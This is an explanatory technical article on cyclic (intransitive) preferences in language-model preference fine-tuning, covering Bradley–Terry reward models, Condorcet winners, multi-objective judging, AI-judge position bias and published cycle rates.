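# Intransitive Preferences in Preference Fine-Tuning and the Blackwell Winner

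## Preference data, reward models and what a cycle is

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which a judge, who may be a person, a group of people or another AI model, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers then adjust the model to produce more of what the judge picks. Suppose the judge compares each pair of three responses, A, B and C, three times. A beats B twice, B beats C twice, and C beats A twice. Preferences that form a loop like this are called intransitive, or cyclic. The usual training methods give each response a score and push the model toward the highest one, but no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. There is also no obvious response to aim for, because for each of the three, the judge usually prefers one of the others. Researchers have therefore borrowed other targets from game theory and voting theory.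 One of them, the Blackwell winner, covers judges who apply several criteria at once. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a training algorithm for language models on a version of it.

The basic quantity is the pairwise preference probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the chance that the judge prefers response y to response y′ on prompt x. For a crowd of annotators, it is the share who prefer y, as defined in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). For a single AI judge whose verdict varies between queries, it is the share of queries in which the judge prefers y. In the example, P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) and P(C ≻ A) are all 2/3. The two directions of a comparison add up to one, so P(A ≻ C) is 1/3, and a response compared with itself gets 1/2. A probability of 2/3 for A over B could mean that two in three annotators firmly prefer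 A or that every annotator wavers, and most methods can't distinguish these cases because they use only the probability.

A language model does not give one fixed response to a prompt. It is a policy, written π, which assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. To compare two policies, draw a response from each and average the pairwise probabilities:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big]$$

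This is the win rate of π over π′. Take a policy that produces A half the time and B half the time. Against a policy that always produces C, it wins 1/2 · 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/2 of comparisons. Against one that always produces A it wins 5/12, and against one that always produces B, 7/12. So a win rate means little unless we know the opponent. Averaging over prompts gives the overall win rate, which can hide large differences between prompts. For example, a policy that wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 30% on another has an overall win rate of 60%.

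### From comparisons to a fine-tuned model

The standard method for preference fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example responses; collecting preference data; fitting a reward model; and reinforcement learning against that reward. The model from the supervised stage usually also serves as the reference policy, the anchor for later training.

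OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so cycles can appear in such data only when rankings from different people, or from the same person on different occasions, are pooled.

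The next step turns comparisons into scores. A reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives each response a number, and developers nearly always fit it under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Put as odds, a response whose reward is higher by t wins at eᵗ to one. Only the difference between two rewards matters. Equal rewards mean an even chance, a gap of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means a 2/3 chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. Fitting is by maximum likelihood: training adjusts r until the comparisons in the data are as probable as the formula can make them, which in practice means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all recorded pairs of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response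 y⁻.

The formula assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at two to one, A has to beat C at four to one, or 80% of the time. In the opening example, A beats C 33% of the time. No choice of rewards can fix this mismatch because, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, numbers on a line are transitive, which makes the Bradley–Terry model transitive too.

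With a reward in hand, the last stage looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses. The second penalizes moving away from the reference policy, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each response than the reference does. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if the new policy produces anything that the reference never would. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses, the divergence is about 0.37 when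 the new policy shifts to 90/10 and 0.69 when it moves entirely to one response.

A reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, so without the penalty a policy will find strange responses that read badly but still get high scores. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit this over-optimisation. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the penalty also preserves some variety in the responses and keeps the optimisation problem well-posed.

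The objective has an exact solution when nothing restricts the form of the policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy starts from the reference and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and grows faster when β is smaller. Suppose the reference produces two responses equally often, and their reward gap is 0.69, so that the judge prefers the better one two times in three. At β = 1, the fine-tuned model produces the better one twice as often as the other. At β = 0.1, it does so 1,024 times as often, or 99.9% of the time. A small β can therefore turn a modest majority among judges into near-certainty in the model, and it also amplifies any mistake in the reward.

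*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model, by solving this last equation for r and fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so it has the same difficulty with cycles as training with a separate reward model.

### Cycles and Condorcet winners

A response y beats y′ when P(y ≻ y′) is above 1/2. Preferences are transitive if, whenever y₁ beats y₂ and y₂ beats y₃, y₁ also beats y₃. A cycle is a sequence of three or more responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions and proves that any set of responses containing a cycle contains one of length three. To see why when no pair ties, suppose A beats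 B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way, so checking for cycles only requires checking triples.

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other. The opening example has none, but a set of responses can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. Zhang and colleagues have the first case in mind when they write that every option loses to another under intransitive preferences, which is too strong as a general statement. Liu and colleagues give a table of four responses with both a cycle and a Condorcet winner. Each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

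| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| y₂ | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| y₃ | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| y₄ | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Here y₁ beats y₂ (0.51), y₂ beats y₃ (0.51) and y₃ beats y₁ (0.54), which is a cycle. But y₄ beats all three, by 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. A policy that always produces y₄ has a win rate of at least one half against any other policy, because its win rate against a mixture is a weighted average of the numbers in the bottom row. That policy is therefore a good target for training, despite the cycle among the other three responses. If y₄ were removed, no remaining response would beat all the others.

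If there are finitely many responses, no ties and no Condorcet winner (a response that beats all the others), the preferences must contain a cycle. Every response then loses to another, so moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it eventually leads back to an earlier response. The converse does not hold, because a cycle may involve only weak responses that no sensible policy would produce. Zhang and colleagues therefore report separately how often a judge's preferences contain a cycle and how often there is no Condorcet winner, which is the more worrying figure for training.

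Both depend on which responses are in the set. Researchers compare only a handful of the enormous number of responses a model can produce to a prompt, and one more sample could add a winner or remove one. The margins in the table are also very small. Distinguishing a true preference probability of 0.51 from an even split takes roughly 10,000 independent comparisons, far more than anyone collects for a single pair, so sampling noise will create some of the cycles seen in real data and hide some true ones.

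### AI judges and checklists

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and much of the feedback in current research comes instead from an AI judge, a language model instructed to score a response or say which of two is better. Repeated comparisons by language models can also produce cycles, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes. Zhang and colleagues use the open-weight model Qwen3-14B as their judge. They show it both responses and ask for a grade on a five-point scale. They query it several times, with the responses in both orders because judges tend to favour one position, then average the grades and rescale them to between 0 and 1. They treat the result as P(y ≻ y′), though it is not quite a probability, because a judge that finds A slightly better on every query can yield the same 0.6 as one that picks A outright six times in ten.

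*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares five AI judges as sources of reward on medical and scientific questions and finds that changing only the judge substantially changes the quality of the resulting policy. Plain averaging of several judges' scores did no better than the best single judge. A preference cycle therefore depends on both the judge and the set of responses, and a different judge might not produce it on the same responses.

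An overall verdict also hides decisions about which qualities matter most. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Each of these qualities is an objective, one respect in which to compare responses. One remedy is to write the objectives down in a rubric. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) use "rubric" to mean a set of criteria for judging responses to a given prompt. They contrast it with a constitution, a list of principles that a developer fixes in advance for all prompts.

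A checklist is a rubric made of yes/no questions. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. They had small models write responses of varying quality, then prompted a larger model to list the ways a response could fail, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. For a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", the checklist items are whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75). An AI judge scores each item from 0 to 100, and when a short program can check the item, as with counting letters, its result is averaged in too. This helps because, as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) observes, judges who only read a response often fail to verify mechanical constraints.

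Breaking the question into a checklist can help an AI judge tell good responses from bad ones. In one example from Viswanathan and colleagues, the user asks for "Hello how are you doing?" in Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several languages. With the checklist, the same judge model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.

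Viswanathan and colleagues then take the weighted average of the item scores. This is a scalarisation, a rule that turns judgements on several objectives into one number or one overall verdict. Because they score each response on its own, the totals cannot form a cycle as long as each response keeps its score, even if the judge's direct comparisons of the same responses do. Zhang and colleagues instead have their judge compare two responses on each checklist item separately, and they do not combine the results. Each comparison therefore gives a list of probabilities, one for each item. Averaging these over the responses of two policies gives a score vector, which contains the win rate of one policy over the other on each objective.

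When two responses are compared on a list of criteria, someone must decide how to combine the scores before one response can be said to beat the other. Suppose response A scores 0.8 against response B on accuracy and 0.3 on brevity. With equal weights, A averages 0.55 and wins. If brevity counts three times as much as accuracy, A's average falls to 0.425 and B wins.

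## How cyclic preferences arise

### Many people, each of them consistent

A crowd can have cyclic preferences even if nobody in it does. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. The first and last groups prefer A to B, the first two prefer B to C, and the last two prefer C to A. Each of these majorities is 2/3, so the crowd has exactly the preferences of the opening example. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the late eighteenth century. Nobody has made a mistake, and asking more people from the same three groups would not remove the cycle.

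Disagreement between people with consistent rankings can only produce fairly weak cycles, though. Anyone who ranks the three responses agrees with at most two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A, so across a group of such people P(A ≻ B), P(B ≻ C) and P(C ≻ A) add up to at most 2. The strongest possible cycle has all three probabilities at 2/3. If all three were well above 2/3 in a dataset, disagreement between consistent people could not be the whole explanation.

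The loop is also easy to break. If a fourth group ranks the responses A, B, C and the original three groups split the rest of the crowd equally, the loop disappears once the fourth group makes up more than a quarter of the crowd. A majority then prefers A to C, so A beats both other responses. More generally, if over half the crowd shares a ranking, that ranking determines all three comparisons.

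There are six possible rankings of three responses. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people who hold each ranking, with every possible mix of shares equally likely, and about 6% of the mixes were cyclic. If each member of a large crowd instead picks one of the six rankings independently and with equal probability, the chance of a cycle is about 9%. Neither figure estimates how often real annotators produce cycles, because their opinions cluster. For many prompts, nearly everyone ranks the same response first.

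Three responses form one triple and ten form 120, and any triple could cycle. Liu and colleagues work out what happens as the number of responses grows under the Luce model, a simple account of how a labeler ranks responses. Each response has a positive weight. The labeler picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from the remaining responses in the same way, until all are ranked. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 on A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, while C, B, A has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. All labelers share these weights but draw their rankings independently.

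The theorem needs bounded weights: they must all lie between two positive numbers a and b, however many responses there are. Then, for any panel of at least three labelers, the chance that the panel's majority votes contain no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses n grows. The proof is short. Any particular ranking of three responses has a probability of at least a²/6b², so m labelers submit a set of rankings that forms a cycle with probability at least (a²/6b²)ᵐ. Call that number q. It may be tiny, but n responses divide into about n/3 separate triples, and the triples are independent of one another. With k triples,

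$$P(\text{no cycle}) \;\leq\; (1-q)^{k}$$

and the right-hand side shrinks by the same factor with every triple added.

A panel of four requires a separate argument that uses groups of four responses, because its majority votes cannot form a three-way cycle if each member ranks the responses consistently. Each of the cycle's three steps would need three of the four votes, or nine in total. A consistent ranking can support at most two of those steps, so four rankings supply at most eight votes.

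With equal weights and three labelers, the exact chance of a cycle in one triple is 1/18. The chance that a set of responses contains a cycle is then at least 44% for 30 responses and at least 99.7% for 300. This guarantee weakens quickly once the weights differ. If the best response has twice the weight of the worst, guaranteeing a 95% chance of a cycle under the formula takes about 124,000 responses with three labelers and about 72 million with five. The true chances are higher, because the proof counts only a small fraction of the triples and only one way for each to cycle.

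These cycles also differ in kind from Condorcet's because they come from asking a small panel. In the Luce model, a labeler ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. If the weights all differ, a large enough crowd would therefore have no cycles, and a reward model could describe its preferences perfectly. Liu and colleagues present their theorem as a fundamental limit on reward models, but under their assumptions it limits only how well a reward can match the majority votes of a fixed panel, and hiring more labelers would help. Condorcet's three groups are harder for reward models, but the Luce model excludes them because it assumes that all labelers' rankings are drawn using the same weights.

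A cycle somewhere among many responses need not involve the best ones, as the four-response table in the previous section showed. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which shows that under the same assumptions, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists also tends to zero, though much more slowly. With three labelers, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. Even a clear favourite is unlikely to beat every rival when there are many. Suppose one response has a weight of 2 and every other response has a weight of 1. Each labeler prefers the favourite to any given rival two times in three, so a majority of three labelers does so with probability 20/27, or 74%. The favourite therefore has a 26% chance of losing to each rival, and among hundreds of rivals, at least one will almost certainly beat it. The result still holds if a few labelers have arbitrary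 preferences (one in a panel of five, for example).

The argument depends heavily on bounded weights, which keep new responses within a fixed ratio of the best, however many we add. This assumption is plausible for open-ended chat but much less so for a question with one right answer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that labelers rank only a few responses in practice. InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine at a time. For nine responses, the argument from separate triples guarantees only a 16% chance of a cycle, even with three labelers and equal weights.

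### Several objectives

One person with several criteria can reproduce Condorcet's paradox alone. Suppose a judge scores three responses from 1 to 3 on three objectives.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

From best to worst, the responses rank A, C, B on accuracy; B, A, C on clarity; and C, B, A on brevity. If the judge prefers whichever response wins on more objectives, B beats A (on clarity and brevity), A beats C (on accuracy and clarity) and C beats B (on accuracy and brevity). The three objectives conflict in the same way as Condorcet's three groups of people did.

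Preferences can also cycle under a rule that considers the size of each win, which counting wins ignores. Suppose the more accurate of two responses wins, unless the accuracy gap is under 8 points, in which case the one with better style wins. Response D scores 70 for accuracy and 9 for style, E scores 75 and 6, and F scores 80 and 3. D beats E and E beats F on style, because each accuracy gap is only 5 points. F beats D on accuracy, because the gap between them is 10 points.

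*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) calls a rule of this type a lexicographic semiorder and reports experiments on human choice built around it. In one example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so the employer treats candidates within three IQ points of each other as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. This is a sensible way to handle a noisy measurement, and it would be equally sensible for someone comparing responses by an accuracy grade that might be off by a few points.

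The judge could instead give each response a total, such as 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × clarity + 0.2 × brevity. In the table above, A gets 2.3, C gets 1.9 and B gets 1.8. Like any set of rewards, these totals can't form a cycle, whatever the scores and weights, as long as the weights stay fixed across comparisons. As Tversky points out, the adding isn't essential. Any method that gives each response its own number and then compares the numbers is transitive, even if the number is a product or the response's worst score. The choice of weights can still change the ranking, and weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would put B first.

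What can create one is combining comparisons instead of scores. Tversky analysed rules that take the gap between two responses on each objective, convert each gap into an advantage or disadvantage, and add these up. Response x beats response y when

$$\sum_i \phi_i\big(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\big) > 0$$

Here uᵢ is the score on objective i, and the function φᵢ converts gaps in that score into advantages. φᵢ increases with the gap, and reversing the gap reverses its sign. If every φᵢ is a straight line, the rule is a weighted sum of scores. Win-counting and the threshold rule are extreme cases. Win-counting treats every gap as plus or minus one, whatever its size, and the threshold rule ignores small accuracy gaps.

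Tversky proved that with three or more objectives, such a rule is transitive only if every φᵢ is linear. With two objectives, it is transitive only if the two functions are the same apart from a rescaling of the gaps, and with one objective it is always transitive. When the condition fails, some combination of scores will produce a cycle, though the responses being compared may not contain one.

One consequence of the theorem is that averaging a score vector, the list of win probabilities on each objective, can produce a cycle even when every objective is transitive and the weights are fixed and equal. Suppose that each objective follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the scores in the table as rewards. A score gap of 1 then means a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Against A, response B wins 73% of the time on clarity, 73% on brevity and 12% on accuracy, for an average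 of 53%. By the same arithmetic, A beats C with 53% and C beats B with 53%, which completes the cycle. Because the logistic function flattens out, B's one large loss lowers its average less than its two small wins raise it. Averaging the log-odds instead would leave all three responses tied, because in the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds are the score gaps, which here average to zero for each pair.

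Whether fixed weights can produce cyclic preferences depends on what they multiply. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) describe the common approach of taking a weighted average of the pairwise preference probabilities on each criterion. The resulting preferences can be cyclic. They also expect people to combine the criteria non-linearly when forming overall preferences, which can produce cycles too.

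Zhang and colleagues, citing Tversky, name scalarisation as one of two common origins of intransitive preferences, alongside inconsistency on a single objective. This claim is too broad, since weighted sums of scores produce transitive preferences in Tversky's own analysis. Zhang and colleagues also write that the checklist method of Viswanathan and colleagues "can lead to intransitivity", but the method gives each response a single weighted total, so its preferences are transitive. The weights change from one prompt to the next, but this doesn't create cycles because the method only compares responses to the same prompt.

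The claim fits one of Zhang and colleagues' own judges much better, an AI model that reads two responses together with the whole checklist and returns a single verdict. Nobody knows what rule the model applies. It could count items, ignore small differences or give an item more weight in one pair than in another, and any of these could produce a cycle.

### One inconsistent judge

An AI judge can have cyclic preferences even on a single objective. One cause is position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of its place in the prompt. For example, suppose a judge rates A at 5.2, B at 5.1 and C at 5.0, but adds 0.3 to whichever response it reads first. If it reads A before B, B before C and C before A, it picks the first response each time, so it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The bias creates a cycle only because the scores are close. If C were rated 4.5, it would lose to A even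 when read first, and there would be no cycle.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had AI judges compare responses from three models at a time. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common when all three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles were more common overall, and how close the models were in quality made little difference. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell good responses from bad ones, so bias decided most comparisons.

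Averaging over both orders fixes this example. A leads B by 0.4 in one order and trails by 0.2 in the other, so A comes out ahead. This requires a judge that reports how strongly it prefers a response. If it only names a winner, A and B win once each and tie. Xu and colleagues found that, for stronger judges, switching positions worked better than showing each pair in a random order. They also found that cycles came from intransitivity in the judge's own reasoning as well as from position bias.

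A cycle can arise when the judge attends to different features in different pairs. In the earlier table of accuracy, clarity and brevity, a judge that notices only the largest difference between two responses would prefer A to B on accuracy, B to C on clarity, and C to A on brevity. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one from counting wins, although the scores are the same, so a cycle may reveal more about how the judge makes comparisons than about the responses. Showing each pair in both orders wouldn't remove the cycle, because the largest difference is the same either way. Such cycles can also arise without an explicit list of objectives, because "helpfulness" covers many features. A single checklist item can too, which may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found that judging items separately reduced cycles but didn't eliminate them.

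Random error also produces cycles. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge gets each comparison right with probability p, independently of the others. The three verdicts form a cycle if the judge gets only the comparison of A with C wrong, which has probability p²(1 − p), or only that comparison right, which has probability p(1 − p)². The total is p(1 − p), so a judge who is right 90% of the time gives a cyclic triple 9% of the time, and one who guesses does so 25% of the time. Among ten responses, the 90% judge produces about 11 cyclic triples on average. A researcher who compares more responses per prompt will therefore find more prompts with cycles, even if the judge is just as accurate.

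Repeating each comparison makes this kind of cycle less common. Taking the majority of five independent verdicts on each pair cuts the rate from 9% to below 1%. Repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, as an AI model may well do when its settings leave little randomness in its answers.

Because people can waver between the same two options, Tversky counts someone as preferring x to y only if they choose x more than half the time. A loop in preferences defined this way can't come from wavering alone. But researchers see only a limited number of choices, which makes it hard to tell a real loop from noise. For this reason, *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), which re-examines Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, disputes that anyone has shown beyond reasonable doubt that individuals have cyclic preferences.

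Scoring responses one at a time avoids these problems only if each response gets a single number. Suppose an AI judge's score varies from query to query, and is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9 for A, 1, 6 or 8 for B, and 3, 5 or 7 for C. All three average 5, but if we draw one score for each response and compare them, A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. Taking each response's average or most common score before comparing prevents such cycles, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes. Asking the judge to compare responses in pairs does not prevent them.

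## How often people and AI judges give cyclic preferences

To interpret a count of cycles, we need to know how many careless judging alone would produce. If a judge errs on each comparison independently with probability e, three responses with a true order form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). So a judge with cycles in 4% of triples may simply be getting about 4% of comparisons wrong.

Some studies instead count the sets of responses that contain a cycle anywhere, and this figure grows quickly with the size of the set. The verdicts on n responses contain no cycle exactly when they match some ranking. A ranking that reverses k of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs in the true order arises with probability eᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ᐟ²⁻ᵏ. Adding this up over all possible rankings gives

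$$P(\text{no cycle}) = (1-e)^{n(n-1)/2} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + q + q^2 + \dots + q^{\,i-1}\right), \qquad q = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

For three responses this reduces to 1 − e(1 − e). The table gives the chance of at least one cycle.

| Error rate | 3 responses | 4 responses | 8 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 34% | 52% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 65% | 84% |
| 10% | 9% | 25% | 88% | 98% |
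| 50% | 25% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A judge with a 2% error rate produces cycles in 2% of triples but in about half of all sets of ten. Real judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking gives another ranking rather than a cycle, so real judges produce fewer cycles than the table shows for the same overall error rate.

### People

The classic evidence that individuals can have cyclic preferences comes from Tversky's experiment with five gambles, which ran from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step cut the prize by 25 cents and raised the chance of winning by 1 in 24. Participants saw the chance only as a shaded part of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay out, and someone who ignored small differences would choose the bigger prize. The difference in chances between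 the first and last gambles was obvious, so the same person might prefer the last to the first, which completes a cycle. Tversky tested 18 students, selected the eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and had them choose between each pair 20 times. Most of the eight produced the predicted kind of cycle.

Tversky chose gambles designed to produce cycles and participants who seemed prone to them, so his experiment is weak evidence of how common cyclic preferences are. Researchers also dispute whether it shows any cyclic preferences at all. In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) trace the controversy to Tversky's statistical analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order.

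Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober show in *Transitivity of preferences* that the results of many experiments designed to produce cycles fit transitive rankings that shift over time. Suppose someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A in 13 of 20 choices each. Tversky's criterion counts this as a loop because each choice has a majority. But the person could have had a consistent ranking on every occasion and changed it between occasions. As with a group of people who each have a consistent ranking, the three probabilities can then add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 1.95. This test is lenient, since a person with a real loop who often wavers would pass it too.

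Later experiments also suggest that few people follow the rule Tversky had in mind, which belongs to a family called lexicographic semiorders that ignore small differences on the most important attribute. Birnbaum (2010) ran three new tests of this family and found few people whose choices fitted any of these rules.

The cycles in an older, simpler study, *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), are harder to dismiss. The mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One was very intelligent, plain and well off. Another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the last was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students (27%) gave cyclic answers, all in the direction that results from choosing whoever is better on two of the three attributes. Coin flips would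 produce cycles at about the same rate, but would split them about evenly between the two directions. If all comparisons had the same error rate, independent mistakes would lead at most 15% of people to give cycles in any one direction. The 17 students therefore appear to have followed the same rule, although May tested only one set of options, which suits that rule unusually well.

None of this involves judging text, and there is no known count of cycles in the human comparisons used to train language models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions, but it reports cycle rates only for AI judges. The form of the data is partly why human counts are missing. One of the paper's sources, Chatbot Arena, shows users two answers at a time, so a typical prompt lacks the three comparisons that a cycle requires. Another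 source infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, counting a comment as preferred to an earlier one if its score is higher. Each comment has a single score at the time of collection, so these preferences cannot form a cycle, whatever the voters thought. Preferences taken from a single InstructGPT ranking cannot form a cycle either.

Researchers sometimes construct cyclic data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* takes responses already rated on several qualities and selects three so that each beats another on a different quality. The resulting data provides a clean test for a training method but can't be used to estimate how often cycles occur.

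We can roughly estimate how often cycles occur from how often annotators disagree. If two annotators share the same true ranking and err independently with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). This is twice the cycle rate for a triple in which a different annotator judges each pair. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed about 27% of the time, which would imply cycles in 13 or 14% of triples. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement between human annotators as low as 65.7%, which would imply 17%. But much disagreement comes from differences in taste, and a person with unusual taste can still be consistent.

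*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and finds that the typical annotator often rates similar prompts inconsistently. This inconsistency makes preference cycles more likely, but it isn't a measure of them, because it occurs across prompts and a cycle involves several responses to the same prompt.

### AI judges

The evidence is much better for AI judges, because researchers can ask them for every comparison they want. Xu and colleagues used responses from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied user instructions, and asked two OpenAI models, now several generations old, to compare three models' responses to each instruction. They did this for four groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of instructions when the models being compared differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when all three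 were about equally good. A judge with transitive preferences would produce the same figures if it made independent errors on about 4% and 9% of comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 21% to 23% of instructions, equivalent to errors on 30% to 35% of comparisons. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences depended on which response came first.

Changing the judge's instructions did not help much. Giving it a checklist reduced cycles slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles. Letting it declare ties made both position bias and cycles worse.

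When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among any three of the 20 models. Smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry model remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own responses won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. Under Bradley–Terry, GPT-4-Turbo's should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus's, but they won 72%. The absence of cycles in the average is reassuring for anyone ranking models, but it matters less for training, because a model learns from preferences on individual prompts. Even stable cycles cancel in the average when they run in opposite directions on different prompts.

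In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency with the source. On coherence, Llama-3.1-70B had cycles in 0.8% of triples, GPT-4o-mini in 1.4%, Qwen-2.5-72B in 2.2% and Mistral-Small-3.1 in 4.1%. Yet between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle, and on fluency two thirds did for Llama. Gupta and Kumar present this as widespread inconsistency that the low overall rates conceal. Much of it follows from the number of summaries, since eight summaries contain 56 triples and a single cyclic triple is enough for an article to count. Articles with any cycles averaged between one and two cyclic triples for Llama and between four and five for Mistral.

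Jahan and colleagues report higher rates on long answers to questions: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. These figures seem to use a different denominator, which excludes triples they call untestable. A triple is untestable if B wins or loses both of its comparisons, because the result of A against C then cannot create a cycle. The exclusion keeps every cyclic triple but only those transitive triples in which B ranks in the middle, which should be a third of them if the labels are random. As shares of all triples, the rates would then be about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%.

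The newest judge with a published cycle rate is JEV, a commercial model from September 2026 that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, had it compare every pair of 80 survey answers about interest rates. Of the 82,160 triples, 639 (0.8%) were cyclic. Comparing short survey answers on one quality is probably easier than choosing the better of two chatbot responses, so the low rate may be due as much to the task as to the judge. None of these studies covers the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026.

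Yu and colleagues report a higher figure for Qwen2.5-Max, 67.96%, but it is the share of responses that belong to non-transitive groups, so it can't be compared directly with the figures above. To find these groups, they draw an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair if the judge picks the same response in both orders, and arrows in both directions if its choice changes with the order. A group is three or more responses in which some path of arrows leads from every response to every other. It counts as non-transitive unless all its pairs have two-way arrows.

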